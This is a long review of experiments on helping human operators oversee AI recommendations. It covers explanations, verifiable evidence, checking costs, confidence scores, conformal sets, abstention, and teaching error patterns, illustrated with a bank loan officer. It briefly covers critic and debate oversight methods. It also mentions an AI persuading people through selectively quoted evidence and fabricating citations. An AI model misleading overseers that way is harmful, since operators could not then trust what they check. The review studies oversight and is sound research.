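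An explanation can also be wrong when the output is sound. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the ten factors that most influenced each recommendation. Eight clinicians set doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the recommended dose, and then with both the dose and the list. On average, their doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the recommended dose, and 0.89 with the list added. The last improvement was not significant, and it may have come partly from seeing the same patients a third time. The clinicians' average confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

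For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the list so that it attached effects to the wrong factors, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank or turned into harm, most of all for the four junior clinicians. The researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so it is unclear how much of the harm was to the accuracy of the doses. But since shuffling the explanations made a difference, the clinicians must have been reading them.

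Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Explanations improved understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and trust in 24 of 33. Clinicians found them useful in 20 of 22. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one was mixed and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, clinicians agreed with the AI 86 per cent of the time on cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI misclassified them. In the other, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate.

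Both positive results came from systems that researchers had designed to stop users accepting answers without thinking, either by making this harder to do or by presenting contrasting arguments. None of the six studies found a clear safety benefit from ordinary explanations. Six is a small number, and most of the 51 studies were at high risk of bias, often because they involved very few clinicians. Still, these results contrast sharply with the ratings of trust and usefulness, so a hospital that relied on those ratings would get much too favourable a picture.

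### What defenders of explanations reply

Haag suggests that explanations often fail because they do not suit the task. This idea comes from cognitive fit theory, which the information-systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed in 1991. According to the theory, people solve a problem better when the form of the information matches the thinking the problem requires. Otherwise they have to translate the information first, which takes effort and leads to mistakes. For example, a line graph is good for seeing whether loan defaults are rising, while a table is better for looking up how many there were in March. Similarly, a counterfactual suits an applicant who wants to know what to change, but is less useful to a loan officer who wants to know whether the refusal was right.

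The best evidence for this reply is Cohen and colleagues' third experiment, in which 80 students answered ten logic questions of the kind used for admission to American law schools. The AI was right on six of them. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5 per cent right, and students who also saw its explanations got 72.5 per cent, which beat the AI's own 60 per cent. The explanations helped students tell right answers from wrong ones, making them more likely to agree with right answers (89.2 per cent instead of 62.5) and to correct wrong ones (47.5 per cent instead of 27.5). A written argument about a written question is easy to compare with the text, whereas students given a visual puzzle had to translate the words into shapes first.

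The figures for wrong answers call for caution because they depend on only four questions and 20 students per group. The paper also reports identical test statistics for the differences in accuracy and in error correction, so at least one of them is probably a mistake. Fit cannot fully explain the results either, because explanations written by human experts were also in words, yet students who saw those got only 55.5 per cent right. The content of the AI's explanations must have mattered too.

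Haag's data also give little support to cognitive fit. Five of the 68 estimates for the comparison with AI alone were unusually large or small. Without them, the share of variation that reflected real differences between studies fell from 50 to 15 per cent, and the average effect stayed at about 0.10. If fit often made a big difference, the remaining studies should have varied more. The five unusual results may have been cases of very good or very bad fit, but nobody measured fit in advance, and without that the theory can explain almost any result afterwards.

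The insulin experiment only partly supports another reply, that researchers have tested weak explanations and better ones would work. Shuffled explanations did harm, but clinicians given the system's real explanations did not do significantly better than with the dose alone, even though experts had refined those explanations over several rounds until they agreed with medical knowledge. Marusich and colleagues' experiment shows that better writing is not enough either. The law-school questions remain the most promising case, and someone should repeat that experiment with many more questions.

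Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments give people no chance to learn how to use an explanation. They reviewed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, people with explanations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.31). With feedback, they tended to do better (0.30), although the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. An officer who is told each time whether the model was right could, in principle, learn which kinds of reasons tend to accompany its mistakes.

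None of the 74 papers compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. There is also evidence against their view. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether it was correct, and explanations still did not improve accuracy. However, that experiment had only 26 cases, including practice, which may be too few for participants to learn much. The idea is plausible and worth testing properly, but it would be hard to apply to lending, because the bank sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepted.

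Explanations also have purposes other than making operators more accurate. Haag notes that accuracy does not measure decision time, mental effort or long-term learning. Developers can use explanations to look for faults before a system goes into use, and people affected by a decision can use them to challenge it. These experiments did not measure any of this, so the data do not count against it. But these other purposes do not show that explanations help operators catch errors. If the bank sends the three reasons to the refused applicant, he may see at once that the two late payments were not his, while the loan officer can read the same reasons without noticing anything wrong.

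## Giving operators evidence they can check

The refused applicant can spot the mistake because he knows which payments he made, but the loan officer has nothing to compare the three reasons with. If the system also showed her the entry in the credit file, with the date and the name of the other bank, she could call that bank to check. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. On their view, faithfulness matters much less for a single decision. An explanation that misreports how the system reached its answer can still help if it lets the operator confirm the answer, while a perfectly faithful one may not help if it is, for example, a list of all the weights in a large linear model.

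Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI outputs only that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, a person has to solve the maze to check this. If the AI also draws the path, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which seem to take very long to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. A drawn path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution, so the check can confirm the AI's answer but cannot refute it.

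The same kind of explanation can help people check an AI's answer in one task and be useless in another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, because the reviewer may call the film terrible elsewhere.

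Even an AI that is usually wrong can help if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine one that identifies 10 per cent of images correctly, working with a person who identifies 80 per cent on her own. If she recognises every correct AI answer and labels the other images herself, she gets the AI's 10 per cent plus 80 per cent of the remaining 90, or 82 per cent.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let the person check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did better even without explanations. This fits the theory very well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already public, which is easier than predicting which explanations will be checkable. For example, they classed written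 arguments about logic questions as uncheckable, but Cohen and colleagues later found large gains from such arguments on law-school questions.

### What checking costs

Operators who can check an answer may still not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from being right. Their account is qualitative, but a simple rule expresses the idea. A person checks if:

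probability of an error × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and each error takes the operator 20 minutes to fix. Checking a case then saves her an average of 0.10 × 20 = 2 minutes, if the check always finds the error. She will skip a check that takes five minutes and make one that takes one minute. If the check finds only half of the errors, it saves just one minute. The saving also shrinks as the AI improves. At an error rate of 1 per cent, even a perfect check saves only 12 seconds.

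Under this rule, operators consider only their own effort and losses. A wrong refusal might deprive an applicant of a house but have no consequences for the loan officer, in which case she would skip checks that the applicant would want her to make. The bank can make checking easier or give her a stronger reason to be right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested both in five experiments with 731 online participants. People had to find the true exit of a maze from four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. On small and medium mazes, drawing the AI's path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, drawing the path reduced this over-reliance. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, presumably because they were tedious to follow.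 In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong exit. Paying 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent also reduced over-reliance.

These experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance under very favourable conditions. Whenever the AI was wrong, the researchers had it draw a path through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully would find the mistake. The reasons given for a wrong loan decision often contain no visible mistake. A real system also could not turn the path blue unless it had already detected its own error.

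### Sources and documents

Sources are the natural evidence to check for factual questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and Theta was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, and some with both.

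| What people saw | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

People who saw only the answer followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people follow more answers of both kinds. Sources made them follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but people who saw sources followed right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones.

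Whether sources alone are the best support depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right half the time, and people who saw only sources got 52.6 per cent of questions right, while people who also saw an explanation got 51.5 per cent. If Theta had been right 90 per cent of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, they would have got 69 per cent right with sources alone and 74 per cent with both.

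Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had sources but did not open them. This difference may be partly because more careful people clicked more. People spent about two minutes on questions where they opened a source, instead of one, which is a reason not to click under the cost rule. Even people who opened a source accepted most of Theta's wrong answers, although the sources were real and generally accurate.

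People in Kim and colleagues' study could also catch some errors without clicking on anything, because three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still accepted wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent. The lower figure comes from only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

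People read much more when the evidence is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were right. Each claim came with two documents that opened inside the page with a click. About two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. A document showed that this came from a quotation taken out of context, which originally referred only to badly placed windmills.

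Participants could use the AI's verdict or say that more research was needed. They used 73 per cent of right verdicts and 36 per cent of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. The d′ was almost the same whether they saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or no explanation. Explanations did lead people to read less, with 55 to 57 per cent opening all the documents, compared with 83 per cent of those who had no explanation.

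Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the AI successfully. Their experiment cannot establish this, because every group had the evidence. (The study is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the two sources are not independent.) The pilot study gives a better idea of how people use evidence. The first three participants often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, because they could decide whether a claim was true without it. The researchers then changed the question to whether people would use the AI's verdict and added a five-minute time limit. An operator who ignores the AI avoids its mistakes but saves no time by having it.

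### The Google DeepMind experiments

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared people with and without evidence. Trained fact-checkers labelled 1,918 sentences, taken from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users, as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

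The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. Online workers without AI help were right on 75.1 per cent individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI only 60.5 per cent. The researchers therefore sent these 280 sentences to people and used the AI's verdict for the rest. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone.

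They then compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each, to find the best way to help people with the 280 hard sentences. One group had no help, and eight saw different combinations of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw one AI output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. The table shows how often individual participants were right under three of these conditions.

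| What people saw | All hard sentences | AI right | AI wrong | d′ | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | about 0.95 | about −0.60 |

(One caption in the paper gives the accuracy without help as 69.3 per cent, but 67.3 fits the other figures. The 45 per cent is also calculated from the other figures. For people who did not see the AI's verdict, d′ and c measure how often they reached the same verdict themselves.)

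Search results with quoted evidence were the only help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Search results without the selected quotations gave only 68.7 per cent accuracy, so the AI's useful contribution seems to have been choosing good quotations. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right but made them do much worse when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, this display mainly moved people's criterion towards the AI's verdict, whereas the evidence alone improved their discrimination.

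The harm from reasoning and verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence, which was the only significant improvement in nine comparisons. People took longer with every kind of help, including evidence, than with none, so evidence apparently helped because they checked more. In a further test, offering people a bonus of an hour's pay for at least 80 per cent accuracy did not reduce their over-reliance on the reasoning and verdicts. This result differs from the maze experiments, possibly because extra effort was certain to reveal a wrong path in a maze but might not reveal a wrong claim.

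The researchers next combined evidence with routing, which means sending the AI's least confident cases to people. In a new round, a majority vote of people with evidence was right on 84.5 per cent of these hard sentences. Using the AI's verdict for the rest brought overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone. The evidence may not explain all of this gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again and had become more practised. Majority voting also helped considerably. Individual participants were right on 75.1 per cent of the hard sentences, which would have given an overall accuracy of about 89.8 per cent. A bank that assigns one officer to each file should expect a result closer to the individual one.

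In a later round with more practised people, individuals without help got 74.1 per cent of the hard sentences right, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, which included the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70.0 per cent. Routing still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3 per cent when people had no help and 90.5 per cent when they had evidence. But routing depends on well-calibrated confidence scores, and the researchers had chosen the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences on which they tested it.

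Routing would also let more than half of the AI's errors through unchecked, which the accuracy figures do not show. The AI made about 236 errors on the 1,918 sentences, and about 125 of them were in the 1,638 sentences that no person would check because the AI was relatively confident about them.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that decision support should often give no recommendation. He imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster says what you should do and defends it, whereas Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. Miller calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

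Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, and that its explanation then gives them reasons to accept it. If they disagree, the system provides little other help. He proposes giving people evidence about every option to help them test their own ideas. He intends this for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to think about, so it would suit a large business loan better than forty routine applications in a day.

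Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of this using the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a fact supports an option:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Here h is the option and x is the fact. Suppose 30 per cent of borrowers who default have two late payments on file, compared with 10 per cent of those who repay. Two late payments then have a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of default. A negative weight would count against default.

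Their participants, who had no special expertise, judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. The other two groups didn't see the prediction. One of them saw the same evidence as the first group, and the other saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges. The group that saw evidence on all three ranges made better decisions than the group that saw the prediction, on a score that also took confidence into account. Their answers matched fewer of the AI's wrong predictions, but also slightly fewer of its correct ones.

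This is encouraging, but participants could still work out the AI's prediction by adding up the evidence. The three price ranges were equally common in the data, so the AI would have predicted the range with the highest total weight. People who saw evidence on all the options also relied more on it and less on their own background knowledge. That could be a problem in oversight, where the operator's own knowledge may be the only way to notice something the system has missed.

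*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer simple recommendations. Withholding a good recommendation can also lead to worse decisions. Across all the sentences in the DeepMind study, the AI was right much more often than the people were, so they would have done better by accepting its verdicts. It makes more sense to show evidence alone in cases where the AI is weak, as Jain and colleagues did.

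### Critics and debate

An operator could also get help from a second AI, called a critic, that looks for mistakes in the first one's work. In another method, called debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Both methods assume that people can more easily confirm a flaw once it is pointed out than find it themselves.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, one of the best-known critics, looks for bugs in code. According to Jain and colleagues, it did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

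Debate has helped most when the judge cannot see the material the debaters can see. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story they were not allowed to read. They were right 88 per cent of the time after reading a debate between two language models, compared with 60 per cent without help. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate between two people and 74 per cent after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

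Jain and colleagues report that earlier studies found little benefit from debate when judges had the same information as the debaters. Their own participants, who could search the web, were right on 64.9 per cent of the hard sentences with debate and 67.3 per cent without help, a difference that was not significant. Debate did not cause over-reliance, but it also did not help when the AI was right. The test was not very favourable to debate, because the AI had no training in arguing for both sides and people had to read at least twice as much text as in any other condition. They may have ignored the debate. On this evidence, debate would probably help a loan officer more with a long contract she has no time to read than with a short application she can read herself.

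### Where checking fails

An operator who checks the evidence a system shows her can still be misled by what it leaves out. In the DeepMind study, a program confirmed that every quotation came from the search results, but the researchers still warned participants that the evidence could be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. The windmill claim shows how a few genuine words can mislead when quoted out of context. Warren and colleagues note that an AI could persuade people by selecting its evidence in this way, though they did not test this. To find out what is missing, the operator would have to do the searching that the system was supposed to save her.

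People also have trouble judging the quality of evidence. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and participants guessed how reliable each document was from its style and format. Some treated statistics as a sign of credibility. Language models can also generate fake citations, which could make an answer look more trustworthy to the many people who never open the sources.

In the loan case, the model's answer and the evidence for it come from the same credit file, so checking one against the other cannot reveal the clerical error. The officer needs evidence the model did not use, such as the applicant's bank statements.

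An operator sometimes has to decide before anyone can check the AI system's answer. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications, where one borrower later repays and the other defaults. The loan officer could not tell them apart using any document available on the day of the decision. She can use bank statements to check that an applicant has paid on time, but not to confirm the model's forecast that he will default. To judge the forecast, she would have to know how often the model is wrong about people like him, which is not in his file.

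## Telling operators where and when the system fails

The bank knows which of its past borrowers repaid, so it can estimate how often the model is wrong about people like him, though only among applicants it accepted. It can show the loan officer this estimate as a confidence score on each recommendation, or explain it in general terms through documentation and training. Both methods tell the officer about the system's capacities and limitations, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to be able to understand.

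### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Suppose a model makes 300 recommendations with 90 per cent confidence and 100 with 60 per cent. If 270 of the 300 and 60 of the 100 are right, the scores are calibrated. If only 225 of the 300 are right, the model is overconfident, because it reports 90 per cent confidence on recommendations that are right 75 per cent of the time. Even calibrated scores can fail to show an officer which files to check. For example, a model that is right on 80 per cent of files could report 80 per cent confidence on every one of them.

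She also needs to know her own accuracy on the same files. Suppose the model is 70 per cent confident about each of 100 files, its scores are calibrated, and she would get 80 of them right alone. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 38 files and she will be right on 24 of those, so she should usually keep her own answer. If she would get only 60 right alone, they will disagree on 46 and the model will be right on 28, so she should usually follow it. Her overall accuracy is a poor substitute for her accuracy on a particular kind of file, because she may judge salaried applicants well and business owners badly. Her accuracy may also fall if long use of the system erodes her skill.

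People take their own confidence into account when deciding whether to follow an AI. In Cohen and colleagues' study, each additional point of confidence that students had in their own answer, on a five-point scale, lowered their odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42 per cent. But these students were mostly wrong when they answered alone, so their confidence may often have been a bad reason to ignore the AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that the best decision rule can be learned more efficiently when the AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with people's confidence in their own predictions.

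Showing people an AI's confidence score does not reliably improve their decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in a model but were not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer.

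People can learn to interpret an AI's confidence score, even a badly calibrated one, if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help, and the AI was counted as right half the time.

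| AI's confidence score | When the AI was usually right | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

With the standard score, participants at first accepted 72 per cent of right answers and 48 per cent of wrong ones. By the end they accepted 90 per cent of right answers and 18 per cent of wrong ones, which raised their d′ from about 0.6 to 2.2. This is a large improvement, but the task was very favourable. Someone who used the score perfectly could have judged 97 per cent of the answers correctly, and real scores are rarely so informative. The loan officer also waits years to learn whether a borrower repays.

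Li and Steyvers model how people read the score with this formula:

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to its confidence. After each round, the person adjusts b and w in proportion to the gap between v and the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong). On average, people started with a b of 0.60 and a w of 0.69, so they read a confidence of 50 per cent as about 65, and 10 per cent as about 29. People given the reversed score had to make w negative. Forty-four per cent of them failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the other groups. Their w ended up close to zero, so they had learned to ignore the score but not to reverse it.

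### Prediction sets

A system can also express uncertainty by giving several possible answers. Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in detail.

Suppose a clinic wants sets that contain the correct skin diagnosis 90 per cent of the time. It takes 99 past cases that were not in the model's training data and gives each a score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. It then uses the 90th lowest score as the threshold. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. A patient with probabilities of 0.55 for psoriasis, 0.20 for melanoma, 0.17 for eczema and 0.08 for ringworm would get a set with the first three.

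The rule for the threshold and the resulting guarantee are:

Threshold = the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉th lowest of the n past scores

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

In the example, n is 99 and α, the error rate the clinic accepts, is 0.10. If the new patient comes from the same population as the past ones, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will need larger sets.

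The guarantee holds on average, not for each patient. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95 per cent of 900 patients with common conditions but only 45 per cent of 100 patients with rare ones, the overall figure is still 90 per cent. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes wrongly call these sets "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee coverage for practically every individual case without assumptions about the data. A clinic can aim for 90 per cent within chosen groups, such as each age band, but this takes more data. The set also does not show how likely each diagnosis in it is, so the doctor still has to choose between psoriasis and melanoma.

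*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. The advantage over other displays is less consistent. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), 599 people each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They were right 41 per cent of the time without AI, 63 per cent with the AI's top answer and its confidence, 64 per cent with its top ten answers, and 66 per cent with a conformal set.

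Some photographs were blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost, which made them unlike the images the model knew. On the easier ones, people did worst with conformal sets (79.5 per cent, compared with 89.6 with the top answer). On the harder ones, the results depended on how large the sets were:

| Hard, altered photographs | No AI | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
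| Smaller sets (average 30 labels) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Larger sets (average 91 labels) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On these photographs, people did worse when shown the AI's top answer and its confidence than when they had no AI. The conformal sets avoided that harm, but where the sets were largest, people did no better than without AI. The sets contained the right label 90 per cent of the time, so people often chose a wrong label even though the right one was in the set.

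### Systems that hold back

When a decision has only two possible answers and the set contains both, the officer learns only that the model is uncertain. The system might as well abstain, giving no recommendation on that file. She then has to decide alone, but she knows the case is probably hard.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI's abstention affects people's willingness to take its advice. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, answering each before and after seeing the AI's response. One group always received advice. The other group read that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help, and then saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two.

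The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, whom the researchers call experts, 53.3 per cent accepted the later advice if the AI had sometimes abstained, and 38.2 per cent if it had not. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1 per cent with abstention and 73.4 per cent without, a difference that was not significant in the main analysis. Actual accuracy did not have the same influence. The self-rated experts also found the tasks less demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues see this as the reason they accepted more advice, though they estimate that it explains only about 2 percentage points of the increase.

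The abstentions were random and the advice was always sound, so the experiment shows only that abstention can make some people more willing to take good advice. It gives no evidence that people got better at spotting bad advice. If the officer assumes that the system's recommendations must be right because it abstains when uncertain, she may check them less carefully.

A bank could also withhold a recommendation because it is likely to make the officer's decision worse. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, base this choice on the value of information:

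Value of information = probability of a wrong decision without support − probability of a wrong decision with support

If the recommendation lowers officers' error rate on one kind of file from 20 to 12 per cent, its value for those files is 8 percentage points. If it raises their error rate on another kind from 15 to 22 per cent, its value there is −7 points, and the bank should hide it. If the bank can provide support on only 30 per cent of files, it should choose those with the highest positive values. To estimate these values, the bank needs some officers to decide files with the recommendation and others to decide the same files without it.

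Giacchetta and colleagues first tried their rule on existing data from people who had sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones. Accuracy was about 79 per cent without AI and 76 per cent when people always saw its prediction. With a limit of 30 per cent, the rule reached about 81 per cent. Showing the prediction whenever the AI was least certain did worse, because uncertainty indicates how hard a case is and not how much support would help. (The Google DeepMind study used low confidence differently, to choose which cases to send to people.)

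They then recruited 545 people for two live experiments in which either the rule or the participants determined when support appeared. On noisy images, where the support was a conformal set, people were right 80 per cent of the time with the rule and 77 per cent when they chose for themselves. On emails, they were right 82 per cent of the time with the rule and 83 per cent when they chose, which was not a significant difference. People followed the AI's prediction on emails less often when it appeared unasked (85 per cent) than when they had requested it (96 per cent). Neither experiment included a group that always saw support or one that never did. Even where the rule works, it improves the officer's decisions by controlling what she sees, and she may learn nothing about where the model fails.

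### Documentation and lessons

Operators usually learn about a system's general limits from documentation, which lists facts such as its training data, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for particular groups. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) gave participants such a card before they looked for traffic lights in blurred street photographs. The card listed the AI's accuracy as 78 per cent overall, but only 62 per cent on images with one to four traffic lights. The second figure is hard to use, because someone who could count the traffic lights would not need the AI. Every group received the card, so the experiment cannot show its effect, but the card was not enough to make the AI helpful. People with the card and the AI were right 77.2 per cent of the time, compared with 78.5 per cent without the AI's help and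 79.0 per cent for the AI alone.

*AI, Take the Wheel* says that "model facts" labels, a similar format for clinicians, improve how well clinicians' trust matches a model's reliability. But the 2020 article it cites, by Mark Sendak and colleagues, presents a design for such a label and does not test its effects.

There is better evidence for teaching operators where errors cluster. A system's error boundary separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people discover this boundary, using a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for having the object checked instead. Marvin was right 80 per cent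 of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average, and players could profit only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

For one player, the AI system, Marvin, always failed on small circles. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and realised only after about 45 rounds that colour did not matter. Players generally did better when one rule described all the errors, such as "red and square", than when there were two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They also tended to do worse when the objects had more visible features. Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to filter out people who were not trying. This may also have removed people who tried and failed to learn, so the results probably overstate how easily people discover where a system fails.

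Mozannar and colleagues tried to save people this search. A program grouped similar photographs where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each set in words, for example as uncongested highways at night. In each lesson, participants classified a photograph with the AI's help, learned whether their answer and the AI's were right, and then read the general rule. The participants, about 50 in each group, then classified 20 photographs each. Those who had taken the lessons were right 82.6 per cent of the time and those who had not were right 77.2 per cent of the time, a significant difference.

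Mozannar and colleagues argue that the rules helped people, not just the practice, because another group did not improve significantly (80.4 per cent) after practising with feedback on examples chosen by a different program, without reading the rules. However, the two trained groups differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, so practice may have produced much of the benefit. Lessons made no difference on multiple-choice exam questions. People using GPT-3.5 were right 74.4 per cent of the time after lessons and 75.0 per cent without them.

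Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the exam lessons had failed. They use two measures to decide whether an error pattern is worth teaching:

Coverage = errors in the group / all errors

Error ratio = errors in the group / correct outputs in the group

Suppose the credit model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 files, and that business owners account for 40 of these errors and 80 correct outputs. The coverage is 40 per cent and the error ratio is 0.5, the minimum that Stringham and colleagues chose for their tests. The officer should check business owners' files more carefully but not override the model on all of them, because overriding them all would correct 40 errors and introduce 80.

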